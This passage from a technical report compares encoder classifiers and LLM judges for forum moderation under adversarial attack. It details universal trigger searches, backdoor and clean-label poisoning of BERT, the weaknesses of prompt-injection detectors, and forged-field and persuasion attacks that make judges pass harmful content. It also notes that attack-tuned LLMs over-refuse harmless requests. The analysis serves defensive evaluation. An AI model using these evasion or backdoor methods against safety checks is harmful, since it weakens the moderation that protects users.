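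A larger model alone made little difference. BERT-Attack turned 87% of correct decisions on long film reviews into errors for both base BERT and BERT-Large. On Yelp reviews, the rates were 95% for base BERT and 92% for BERT-Large.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that TextFooler succeeded against BERT 93.75% of the time, while BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa and TextFooler never succeeded against Flan-T5, a model that generates text. The RoBERTa result comes from only seven attempts, and an attack that works 35% of the time would fail all seven about 5% of the time. The researchers also tested RoBERTa on answering questions and BERT on classifying film reviews, so the difference between those two models may come from the task.

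The BERT result has problems too. Before the attack, the model classified only 48% of the reviews correctly, which is no better than chance. It had apparently not learned the task, so its failures under attack are weak evidence of how a properly trained classifier would behave.

Other recent tests suggest that BERT-family classifiers remain easy to mislead, though success rates vary with the attack and the task. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports success rates of 55% to 67% for TextFooler and 19% to 38% for A2T across several training arrangements. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a BERT-based detector that reads web requests, rather than ordinary prose, to identify attacks on websites. It held up reasonably well against four black-box attacks but was more vulnerable to a version of A2T that used the detector's gradients. TextFooler was the least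 successful of the five attacks.

*Modeling the Attack* tests a detector of AI-written text built on ModernBERT, the newest encoder in these studies. The detector's AUROC against synonym replacement was 0.962. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 53.3% of AI-written texts altered with a mix of word-level changes and 51.2% of those with every sentence paraphrased.

A detector of AI-written text relies heavily on style, and rewording changes style directly. An abuse classifier should depend more on meaning, so ModernBERT might do better on the forum. The study also has no matching result for the original BERT, so we can't tell how much of the performance comes from the newer encoder and how much from training on altered texts.

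None of these studies ran the same attack program against an older and a newer encoder on the same task and then asked people whether the altered texts kept their labels. Without that comparison, an operator has no good reason to assume that ModernBERT is much harder to attack with synonyms than BERT.

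## Short strings that change the verdict on many inputs

An attacker who misspells words or swaps synonyms has to find new edits for every text. A universal trigger is one short string that changes the verdict on many texts, so one person can find it and anyone else can copy it. On the forum, a user with such a string could paste it into any abusive comment without knowing how the classifier works.

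### How the search works

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, described a method that later researchers built on. It looks for the string t that minimises

average over texts x of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

Here f is the classifier, (t; x) is the text with the string in front, ỹ is the label the attacker wants and L is the loss for that label.

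Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label positive film reviews negative. The search has five steps:

1. Put a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every review in a batch of positive ones.
2. For each placeholder word, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's embedding, and average it over the batch.
3. Use the averaged gradient g to estimate how much the loss would change if another word from the vocabulary took that place.
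4. Run the classifier with the most promising candidates (20 per position in this experiment) and keep the one that gives the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat with new batches until the string stops improving.

The estimate in the third step is the one HotFlip uses for characters, applied to word embeddings:

change in L ≈ (e(new) − e(old)) · g

This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds. If "the" has the embedding (0.2, 0.1) and the averaged gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), a candidate at (1.0, 0.0) scores 0.8 × (−1.5) + (−0.1) × 0.5 = −1.25, so it should lower the loss. A candidate at (0.3, 0.9) scores +0.25, so it should raise the loss. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the classifier once.

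Averaging over a batch makes the trigger universal. If a word lowers the loss on one review and raises it on the next, its average effect is near zero, so the search keeps only words that push most reviews in the same direction.

The search needs white-box access, either to the target or to a substitute model, but using the trigger doesn't.

### What the triggers did

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a film-review classifier. They excluded opinion words from their search, because putting "awful" in front of a positive review could change what a reader thinks of it. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another three-word string cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer strings did more damage. On positive reviews, one word reduced accuracy to 46% and ten words to 13%.

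The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. The researchers added one word to the start of the second sentence. They ran the search on two models and held out a third, which used a different kind of word embedding.

| Correct label | Added word | Accuracy of a model used in the search | Accuracy of the model kept out |
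|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5% → 0.15% | 90.9% → 0.5% |
| Neutral | nobody | 79.7% → 8.5% | 83.0% → 13.6% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 84.8% → 70.9% | 85.2% → 60.7% |

The triggers transferred almost perfectly for entailment, but the near-zero accuracies exaggerate how wrong the models were. Because "nobody" is a negative word, a reader might agree that a sentence beginning with it contradicts the first sentence. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same problem in fact-checking, where the strongest triggers were often negations that made the attacker's label correct. The film-review results are better evidence because the researchers had excluded opinion words.

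All these models used designs older than BERT, so a forum operator can't tell from the figures how often a trigger would work on a modern encoder.

### Why one string works on many texts

A classifier learns which words tend to appear with which label in its training data, whether or not the words have anything to do with the label's meaning. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the strength of such a link:

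PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a training set has 10,000 film reviews, half of them negative. The word "sequel" appears in 40 reviews, of which 32 are negative. The chance that a review is negative and contains "sequel" is 0.0032. If the word and the label were unrelated, it would be 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002. The PMI is therefore log 1.6, or 0.47. For the positive label it is log 0.4, or −0.92.

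"Sequel" is four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. A simple classifier that treats each word separately would multiply the odds of a negative label by four whenever the word appeared. If the classifier initially gives a review a 95% chance of being positive, or odds of about 20 to 1, an attacker can change the label to negative by adding three different words that each have the same four-to-one link.

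| Words added | Odds of positive | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.25 to 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.31 to 1 | 0.24 |

The review still contains all its praise, but three irrelevant words outweigh it. An encoder processes words in context and doesn't multiply odds like this, but it can still learn to rely on single words, as with "beautiful".

Wallace and colleagues checked this explanation on the inference models. Most of their trigger words had a PMI near the top of the vocabulary, and "nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word. They then added high-PMI words without running the gradient search. Adding "tv" cut one model's accuracy on entailment to 1.45%, although "tv" doesn't negate anything. An attacker who has the training data may therefore be able to find triggers by counting words, without any access to the classifier.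 Keeping the weights secret gives little protection if the operator trained the classifier on a public dataset.

The same explanation accounts for the weak results on contradictions. The researchers suspected that the models had learned to predict entailment when the two sentences shared many words. A fixed string can't increase that overlap, because it is chosen without seeing the sentences. Triggers should work best when the label the attacker wants has characteristic words. Abuse has many such words, while acceptable comments can be about anything. On the forum, false alarms may therefore be easier to cause than evasion, as with TextFooler and fake news.

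### Harmless text with suspicious words

Classifiers that learn to rely on certain words also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. For example, a programmer might ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code, and "ignore" is common in instruction attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports that ProtectAIv2, a widely used detector, flagged such a question as an attack and gave "ignore" far more weight than the rest of the sentence.

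They built a test set called NotInject to measure how often this happens. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless requests, then looked for words with a large difference:

Δr(word) = rank in harmless text − rank in attacks

A word ranked 3,000th by frequency in harmless requests and 40th in attacks would have a rank difference of 2,960. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words with no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked the sentences.

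The table compares false alarms on these sentences with false alarms on ordinary harmless text.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, NotInject | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
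| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Li and Liu's comparison of an accuracy below 60% to random guessing is therefore misleading. LlamaGuard3 scores nearly 100%, but it misses most attacks. The increase in false-alarm rate from ordinary text to NotInject is more informative. ProtectAIv2's rate tripled, which is strong evidence that it relies on suspicious words. PromptGuard and Fmops flagged most ordinary text too, so suspicious words explain only part of their errors.

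InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, built on the encoder DeBERTa. After a first round of training, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was a shortcut it had learned. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with the sentences added to its training data. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the detection rate rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Fine-tuning the existing detector on the same data only reduced false alarms to 31.9%. The conference version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renames the detector and reports a similar advantage over earlier detectors.

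The improvement may be smaller on real requests, because the same language model wrote the new training sentences and the test sentences. Shire and Kim (2026) provide evidence for this in *PIDS-Bench*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa to detect instruction attacks. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts in a test set from its usual sources, but 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public datasets, that mentioned subjects such as security or system prompts. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written themselves, but the rate on the public prompts stayed far above their 10% target.

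Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem either. When Shire and Kim required an F1 score of at least 0.95 (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct), DeBERTa's lowest achievable false-alarm rate on the public prompts averaged 22.6%. Many of the errors were confident. In one training run, about a third of all the difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim chose the prompts for their subject matter, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, but they are relevant to a service whose users often discuss security.

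Their simplest detector, a list of keywords and patterns, caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test but flagged 22.9% of the difficult harmless prompts, which suggests that such words are weak evidence of intent. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) likewise found that a detector often misclassified text about instructions or security as an attack.

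Some newer models do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one suspicious word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite flagged 1.8% (two sentences) and 10.6% (twelve). These models check for many kinds of harm and don't specialise in instruction attacks, which may partly explain the low rates. Two general safety models in Shire and Kim's tests also raised fewer false alarms than the specialised detectors Shire and Kim had trained, but they missed more than half the attacks.

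LLMs can learn the same shortcut. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied LLMs fine-tuned to resist instruction attacks. Inserting a single token common in attack data increased refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%.

On the forum, the likely victims are people who quote an insult to report it or who discuss abuse they have received. An attacker can exploit this by provoking other users into repeating words the classifier associates with abuse.

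### Planted triggers

An attacker who can influence training can create a shortcut instead of finding one. The resulting classifier behaves normally unless a text contains the attacker's trigger. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

The attacker might supply the pretrained model. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered a developer who downloads a tampered copy of BERT and fine-tunes it on clean data. The backdoor has to survive that fine-tuning, so they used very rare strings such as "cf" as triggers. Fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a string that almost never appears in the training data. For film reviews, they replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words associated with praise. They also adjusted the rest of the network so that fine-tuning would interfere less with the backdoor.

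After fine-tuning, the triggers made the classifier label every negative review positive. Its accuracy on normal reviews was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a classifier built on the genuine BERT, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. The triggers also worked on every text in a test of toxic comments, but on only 58% of spam emails. Kurita and colleagues think the emails contained too many obvious signs of spam for the triggers to outweigh.

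These results are for an attacker who had the developer's fine-tuning data. The attack still worked on every negative review when the attacker used film or business reviews from a different source instead. The developer's training settings mattered more. A higher learning rate and smaller batches reduced the success rate on film reviews to 63%, though it stayed at 100% on toxic comments.

Kurita and colleagues point out that their attack reverses the one by Wallace and colleagues, who kept the model fixed and searched for a trigger. In Kurita's version, the attacker chooses the trigger and changes the model. The trigger can be an ordinary name. When the researchers used the names of five technology companies, the attack again succeeded every time.

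An attacker can also plant the trigger in the training data. An obvious method is to add it to abusive comments and label them acceptable, but anyone who checks the labels will notice. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, studied a less visible method in which the attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already have the desired label, so every label remains correct.

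This often works poorly, because the classifier can already predict the label from the rest of the text, so training gives the trigger little weight. Kirci and Gursoy therefore trained a substitute model and used it to find the texts whose correct labels seemed least likely. For example, when a positive review reads like a negative one, the trigger is the most useful clue to its label. They altered 2% of the training data, which was 450 reviews in a film dataset or 154 comments in a hate-speech dataset. The table gives success rates against BERT.

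| Trigger | Film reviews, random selection | Film reviews, least likely texts | Hate speech, least likely texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 10.0% | 62.0% | 100% |
| Rare word | 6.5% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| Biblical style | 81.7% | 99.0% | 21.0% |
| Particular sentence structure | 40.7% | 95.3% | 36.3% |

Accuracy on normal film reviews stayed between 90.6% and 92.8%, compared with 93.0% without poisoning. Across four models, three datasets and four kinds of trigger, choosing the least likely texts raised the average attack success rate from 42.2% to 67.7%.

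The average for random selection is probably too low. In nearly all the hate-speech runs where an attack never succeeded, accuracy on normal comments was exactly 86.0%. Those classifiers had probably learned to give almost every comment the same label, so their resistance to the trigger means little. The film-review results for BERT don't have this problem.

Kirci and Gursoy also assumed that the attacker could read the whole training set. That is realistic for a public dataset and partly realistic for a forum that trains on its own public comments. A determined user could post 154 harmless comments there, but couldn't be sure that the operator would train on them.

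Searching the training data for a suspicious phrase may not reveal poisoning. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes attacks on sentiment classifiers that typically use 1 to 50 poisoned examples, none containing the trigger phrase. Kurita and colleagues suggest testing the finished model instead, by adding each word in the vocabulary to sample texts and measuring how often it changes the label. In the film-review and toxicity models, their planted triggers stood out as rare words with an unusually strong effect. The triggers were harder to spot in the spam model, and the test would miss a trigger that needs several words together. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) reports that selecting a cleaner part of the training data and fine-tuning BERT on that alone largely prevented backdoors in film-review classifiers.

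Keeping the LLM judge doesn't avoid the risk of backdoors. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) shows that poisoned examples can train a language model to respond to a trigger phrase across many classification tasks, including ones the attacker didn't poison. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes backdoored LLMs that label harmful requests safe when a trigger is present. Because the vendor controls a commercial judge's training, the forum's operator depends on the vendor's precautions. If the operator trains its own classifier instead, it has to check the data and the downloaded model itself.

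### Filtering out the strings

The phrases that Raina and colleagues found for LLM judges also work on many texts. But a judge can be vulnerable to a reusable instruction too, and that instruction can be a normal sentence. A trigger for a classifier has to work through learned associations between words and labels, and searching for the strongest associations usually produces nonsense, which is easier to filter out.

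One way to detect nonsense is to measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(word | preceding words))

Suppose the average negative log-probability per word is 4 for the 57 words of an ordinary comment and 9 for a three-word trigger. The comment alone has a perplexity of about 55 and the trigger about 8,100. Together they average 4.25, which gives a perplexity of only about 70. A filter that measures whole comments would probably miss the trigger, so it has to examine a few words at a time. But short runs of slang, usernames or misspelt words on a forum can also have high perplexity, and the filter would raise false alarms on them.

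Attackers can also search for more natural strings. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) uses a text generator to propose fluent phrases. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) used Wallace and colleagues' search but allowed only common grammatical patterns and penalized strings for perplexity. One resulting phrase was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Their best triggers reduced accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to between 4% and 9%.

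These phrases are readable, but they express strong opinions. A reader who sees one in front of a positive review might reasonably call the review mixed or negative, so the drop in accuracy overstates the classifier's errors. Just typing "bad bad bad" in front of the reviews cut accuracy to 38%. The experiment shows that triggers can be grammatical, but not that a grammatical trigger can be effective without changing the correct label.

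An operator who discovers a trigger can block that exact string, a defence that doesn't work against synonym substitution. But this protection may not last. Wallace and colleagues got similar results each time they restarted their search from different random strings, which suggests that many effective triggers exist.

Planted triggers are harder to filter because the attacker can choose text with normal perplexity, such as a company name or an ordinary sentence. *BITE* (2022) spreads the planted association over thousands of words. The most useful are adverbs that fit naturally into most sentences, so there is no single unusual string to block.

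## LLM judges and classifiers compared under attack

Researchers have mostly tested LLM judges with commands, and encoder classifiers with misspellings, synonyms and triggers. We can't compare success rates across the two sets of experiments because the tasks, texts and definitions of success differ. The forum's operator needs results for both designs on the same texts, with and without an attack.

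### Accuracy when nobody attacks the detector

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders from the ModernBERT family, Ettin-150M and Ettin-400M (150 million and 400 million parameters), to recognise harmful answers from chatbots. The test set contained 42,899 exchanges in which an attacker tried to get a harmful answer from one of four chatbots. The attacks targeted the chatbots, not the detectors, so the study measures detection rates. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from other figures in the study.

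| Detector | Type | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | LLM judge | 79% | 1.4% |
| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o-mini) | LLM judge | 89% | 3.2% |
| JailbreakBench judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM judge | 51% | 0.7% |
| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | LLM judge | 99% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | LLM that writes a label | 45% | 7.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | LLM that writes a label | 34% | 2.1% |
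| Ettin-150M | Encoder classifier | 58% | 2.4% |
| Ettin-400M | Encoder classifier | 85% | 9.8% |

The encoders did better than the Llama Guard models overall but worse than the best LLM judges. The AILuminate judge beat Ettin-150M on both measures, and the SorryBench judge beat Ettin-400M on both. The LLM judges differed greatly, so whether an encoder is an improvement may depend on which judge it replaces.

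Small gaps in the table mean little because the labels are doubtful. According to the paper, each exchange inherited its label from the original prompt, so a chatbot's refusal of a harmful request would count as harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the published rates, which imply that just under 5% of the exchanges were labeled harmful, even though JailbreakBench alone supplied 100 harmful requests among the 1,400 prompts, or 7%.

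The training labels came from safety judges, which can be unreliable on this kind of material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that one widely used judge was right only 45% of the time on some answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

Both encoders read only the last question and answer of a conversation. When attackers split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions, Ettin-150M missed 51% of the harmful exchanges and Ettin-400M missed 12%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the model's larger size. But Ettin-400M also flagged nearly three times as many exchanges overall, so part of the improvement comes from flagging more exchanges of all kinds.

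The encoders' clearest advantage was speed. On the same machine, Ettin-150M processed up to 245 exchanges per second and Llama Guard 4 about 1.3.

A study from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, found a much wider gap in accuracy. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, collected 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots, including some that resembled attacks. They added 159 attacks that an automated program had developed against such chatbots. Their LLM judges had to categorise each request, criticise their own draft verdict and then give a final one. The false-alarm rates are again calculated from the published figures.

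| Detector | Type | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Encoder classifier | 16% | 4.8% | 0.04 s |
| ProtectAI | Encoder classifier | 40% | 17% | 0.04 s |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Fine-tuned LLM | 54% | 9.6% | 1.00 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Fine-tuned LLM | 74% | 1.9% | 0.53 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | LLM judge | 87% | 3.9% | 1.52 s |
| GPT-5.1 | LLM judge | 79% | 0.4% | 4.04 s |

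GovTech deployed the Gemini judge for public chatbots in Singapore. The experiment by Le and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that "shallow classification" can't recognise indirect attacks, because they used the encoders as downloaded, without training them on the chatbots' traffic or adjusting their thresholds. The judges' prompt, by contrast, had rules for that kind of traffic, such as treating ordinary formatting requests as harmless. The results are a good reason not to deploy a downloaded detector unchanged, but they don't show how a classifier would perform after fine-tuning on local examples.

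More computation didn't reliably improve the judges. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning lowered accuracy for every model tested, and every combination of four judges did worse than the best three of the four.

On hate speech, which is closer to the forum's problem, the two designs performed almost equally well. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge about 7,800 texts that people had already labelled, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.865. The best trained classifier, TweetHate, scored 0.864 in the original study and 0.844 when Becker and colleagues ran it again. Compared with TweetHate in the original study, GPT-5-mini caught more of the hateful texts (92% against 81%), but a smaller share of its flags were correct (82% against 89%).

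However, LLMs had written all of those texts. On hate speech written by people, TweetHate's F1 score was only 0.663, and Becker and colleagues didn't test the judge on it. An operator therefore needs to test both designs on the forum's own comments before assuming that either is accurate enough.

### Identical attacks on eight systems

Li and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of LLM judges and classifiers under attack. They tested Jev, five LLM judges (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM), Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 is the only encoder classifier in the group, because Llama Guard 3 generates its label as text.

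For each test case, every system in a task received the same attacker-written content, formatted for that system's input. Jev and the LLM judges also answered the same questions. The researchers made fifty attack variants in thirteen families, including commands, justifications, forged data fields, padding, translations and adaptive searches.

They used four tasks:

- Input moderation asks whether a message to a chatbot is harmful. Jev and the LLM judges answered four yes-or-no questions about kinds of harm and rated the severity from 0 to 3. Fixed thresholds then determined whether the software passed the message, blocked it or sent it for review or support.
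- Injection detection asks whether the output of a software tool contains an instruction meant to change an AI assistant's behaviour.
- Routing asks which action an assistant should take next, much as in Wu and Lim's experiment.
- Phishing detection asks whether an email is phishing or legitimate.

Each detection task had 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases. The next table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate, before any attack on the detectors.

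| System | Input moderation | Injection detection | Phishing detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% / 27% | 97% / 0% | 62% / 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% / 15% | 95% / 0% | 64% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% / 17% | 97% / 0% | 61% / 0% |
| Three GLM judges | 81–89% / 9–12% | 98% / 0% | 77–81% / 0–1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not tested | 30% / 9% | 52% / 10% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Not compared | 64% / 5% | Not tested |

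Jev's 27% false-alarm rate is the highest for moderation, but it doesn't apply to ordinary traffic because the harmless requests in this test were designed to resemble the harmful ones.

Prompt Guard 2 would have done worse in the table with the shared threshold of 0.5. It scored most texts containing an injection far below that, with a median of 0.002, and would have flagged none of them. Li and colleagues lowered its threshold, aiming to flag about the highest-scoring 1% of harmless texts, but many of those texts had identical scores, so the actual false-alarm rate was 5%. They measured that rate on the same harmless texts they used to choose the threshold, so it may differ on new ones. Even with the lower threshold, a smaller version with 22 million parameters detected only 11% of the injections.

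The systems also differed in how consistently they judged repeated inputs. When given the same moderation requests again, Jev changed its decision 1% of the time and the LLM judges 4.8% to 8.6%. On phishing emails, Jev and Llama Guard 3 never changed their decisions, while the LLM judges changed theirs 1.5% to 5.2% of the time. A 5% attack success rate would therefore be a real effect for Jev but could be noise for an LLM judge.

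### Attacks on input moderation

Simple commands and claims of a legitimate purpose got at most 6% of the flagged requests past any system. Telling the judge to ignore its question never worked. These rates are far below the 42% that Maloyan and Namiot measured for plain commands in submitted content, perhaps because Li and colleagues used newer models and a task with clearer rules.

This makes replacing a current LLM judge less useful to the operator, because the attack route that an encoder would close may already be hard to use. But most of the commands in this test had fixed wording, whereas Hu and colleagues found theirs by searching, and those usually worked on Jev.

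A different kind of sentence worked much better. It left the harmful request in the message but narrowed what the message asked for and gave a reason for asking. It got 56% of the flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra, 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% to 28% past the GLM judges, compared with 9% past Jev.

To find out why, Li and colleagues tested the two parts of the sentence separately.

| Added text | Jev | GPT judges | GLM judges |
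|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose only | 0% | 5–6% | 0–1% |
| Narrower request only | 0% | 56–57% | 32–55% |
| Both | 9% | 54–56% | 15–26% |

The narrower request changed the LLM judges' decisions. Adding the purpose made the GLM judges more cautious, possibly because it made the harmful subject more prominent. Jev's decisions changed only when both the narrower request and the purpose were present.

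Some of these passes may be correct, because a message that quotes a harmful request but asks a narrower question may deserve a different verdict. The LLM judges seem to have assessed the answer the message asked for, while Jev assessed the request quoted in it. Li and colleagues didn't record how a chatbot would have replied, so they can't tell how many passes would have led to harm.

The forum has a similar problem with a comment that quotes an insult and asks why people use it. A system that focuses on the quoted words resists this kind of change better but also flags more innocent users. Jev's low attack success rate and high false-alarm rate may have the same cause.

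Jev also resisted only by a small margin. The narrower request alone lowered its average severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, and a slightly stronger sentence might have been enough to reach the threshold of 2.0.

When the full sentence affected Jev, it usually also lowered Jev's confidence. The sentence weakened 19 of 79 decisions, and 7 of those requests passed. All 7 had a severity confidence below 0.7, so a confidence threshold at that level would have sent them to a person. In JevAdvBench, by contrast, commands and flawed arguments often led Jev to give wrong answers with high confidence.

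Translating flagged requests into Chinese got 8% to 14% of them past Jev and the LLM judges, with no clear difference between them. An earlier run appeared to show a large difference, with 8% getting past Jev and 23% to 38% getting past the LLM judges, but the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests. The difference disappeared once the researchers had a translation of every request. Replacing letters with lookalikes never worked on Jev, but two other ways of encoding the text worked about 10% of the time.

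Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on the 50 flagged requests closest to each system's threshold. Their program added phrases from a list of nine and kept those that helped, using at most eight queries per request. It succeeded 5 times against Jev and 11 times against GPT-6 Astra, a gap that could be chance. When the systems returned only their decisions, the counts changed to 4 and 14, so hiding the probabilities gave little protection. Most of the phrases had already worked on LLM judges, so the comparison favours Jev.

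The search took about 200 seconds against Jev and 1,600 against GPT-6 Astra. A faster detector therefore lets an attacker try more changes in the same time unless the operator limits attempts, and an encoder would be even faster.

Attackers can also cause false alarms. Adding a reassuring sentence to harmless requests raised the share flagged by the GLM judges from 9–12% to 19–31%. The change for Jev and the GPT judges was within the noise floor.

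### Attacks on phishing detection

The attacker added forged data fields to the message, made to look like the result of an earlier safety check. On input moderation, these forgeries never got a request past Jev and succeeded at most 9% of the time against the LLM judges. But on phishing detection, one forgery made Jev pass 19% of the emails it had previously flagged, another 24%, and the two together 29%.

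The combined forgery succeeded 33% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, 28% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8% to 11% against the GLM judges. Jev was therefore about as vulnerable as the GPT judges, though its rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%) because it had flagged only 62 emails before the attack.

Forged fields that stated a verdict on the email worked, but those that only claimed approval from someone in authority succeeded 3% to 5% of the time against Jev.

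Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of judgment each task requires. The harm in a harmful request is explicit, and a forged verdict doesn't remove it. Phishing has no single decisive sign, so the detector has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, and a forged verdict may act as one more piece of evidence.

Their design allows another explanation. On moderation, the software passed a message only if the probabilities for all four kinds of harm stayed below 0.35. On phishing, an attack had to push only one probability below 0.50. Also, only 5 of the 79 harmful requests that Jev flagged were within 0.2 of the threshold. Jev missed 38% of the phishing emails even without an attack, so many of those it caught may have been borderline. In Wu and Lim's experiment, most of the successful attacks were on cases with a small margin. Because the researchers changed the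 task, the number of questions and the thresholds together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

The forum's task has features of both. A direct insult is an explicit sign of abuse, but recognizing harassment through sarcasm or insinuation requires judging the comment as a whole. An operator should test the two kinds of comment separately, because a good average score could hide poor performance on sarcasm and insinuation.

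The highest attack success rate in the study was against Llama Guard 3. Adding one sentence that claimed the email had a harmless purpose made it miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before, about 32 of 52. The same sentence never worked on Jev and worked 0% to 28% of the time against the LLM judges. Llama Guard 3 had given the same answers every time the researchers repeated the original emails, so the added sentence caused the change, and consistency on repeated emails didn't protect it from the attack.

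The same sentence had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2 in the injection detection test, where it raised the share of injections flagged from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained to find injections treats any statement about the input as a sign of an attack.

This apparent improvement may be another case of a classifier reacting to suspicious wording. The researchers don't report how often Prompt Guard 2 flagged harmless texts containing the sentence. If it flagged most of them, an attacker could cause false alarms by adding such a sentence to harmless texts. The two results show that a classifier's reaction depends on its training, but they come from different tasks, so they don't show that Prompt Guard 2 would have done better on the phishing emails.

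### How much this tells us about encoders

The study tested Prompt Guard 2 against only one of the thirteen attack families. It did not try translations, lookalike characters or adaptive searches on Prompt Guard 2, and it included no synonym attacks or universal triggers at all. Giving every system the same attack compares them fairly on that attack, but these attacks mostly came from research on LLM judges or targeted Jev's input format, so Prompt Guard 2 could be easy to mislead in ways the study never tried.

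Llama Guard 3 isn't an encoder, so its result is little evidence of how robust a network like BERT with a fixed classification head is. Its failure does show that training a model for safety doesn't make it robust, which is useful to someone choosing a product.

The comparison of Jev with the LLM judges has two other limits. The researchers used a service that didn't return the judges' token probabilities, so they prompted each judge to write a probability in its answer, which may make the judges look less robust than they are. The conclusion about tasks that need an overall judgment is based on one collection of English phishing emails.

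Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) provide a better test of an encoder in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, though they compare it only with other typed decision models. Their program, LEVER, writes comments that argue for a wrong answer without adding any facts. In one task the model had to rate a film review on a five-level scale, and the comments offered other readings of the reviewer's words. The attacker could add up to ten comments, labelled as coming from outsiders, and make up to 100 queries. A separate language model discarded any comment that added a fact, gave a command or claimed authority.

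The LEVER attack changed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions. When another model rechecked the successful comments for new facts and other violations, the rate fell to 30.1%. The researchers then ran the attack on five open models and compared each with Jev on questions that both had answered correctly.

| Model | Built on | LEVER's success | Success against Jev on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
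| laya | ModernBERT encoder | 54% | 15% |
| kev-0.8B | Qwen language model | 62% | 31% |
| kev-4B | Qwen language model | 48% | 29% |
| kev-9B | Qwen language model | 47% | 28% |
| strands-decider | Qwen language model | 67% | 30% |

The encoder's architecture didn't protect it from persuasive text. It was about as vulnerable as the models built on LLMs, even though the comments contained no commands.

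The result for laya comes from only 54 questions. Before the attack, laya had rated just 33 of 100 film reviews correctly, so some of its correct answers may have been close to its decision boundary. Unlike the forum's proposed classifier, laya also reads a question. Wang and colleagues didn't test an LLM judge.

### The missing test

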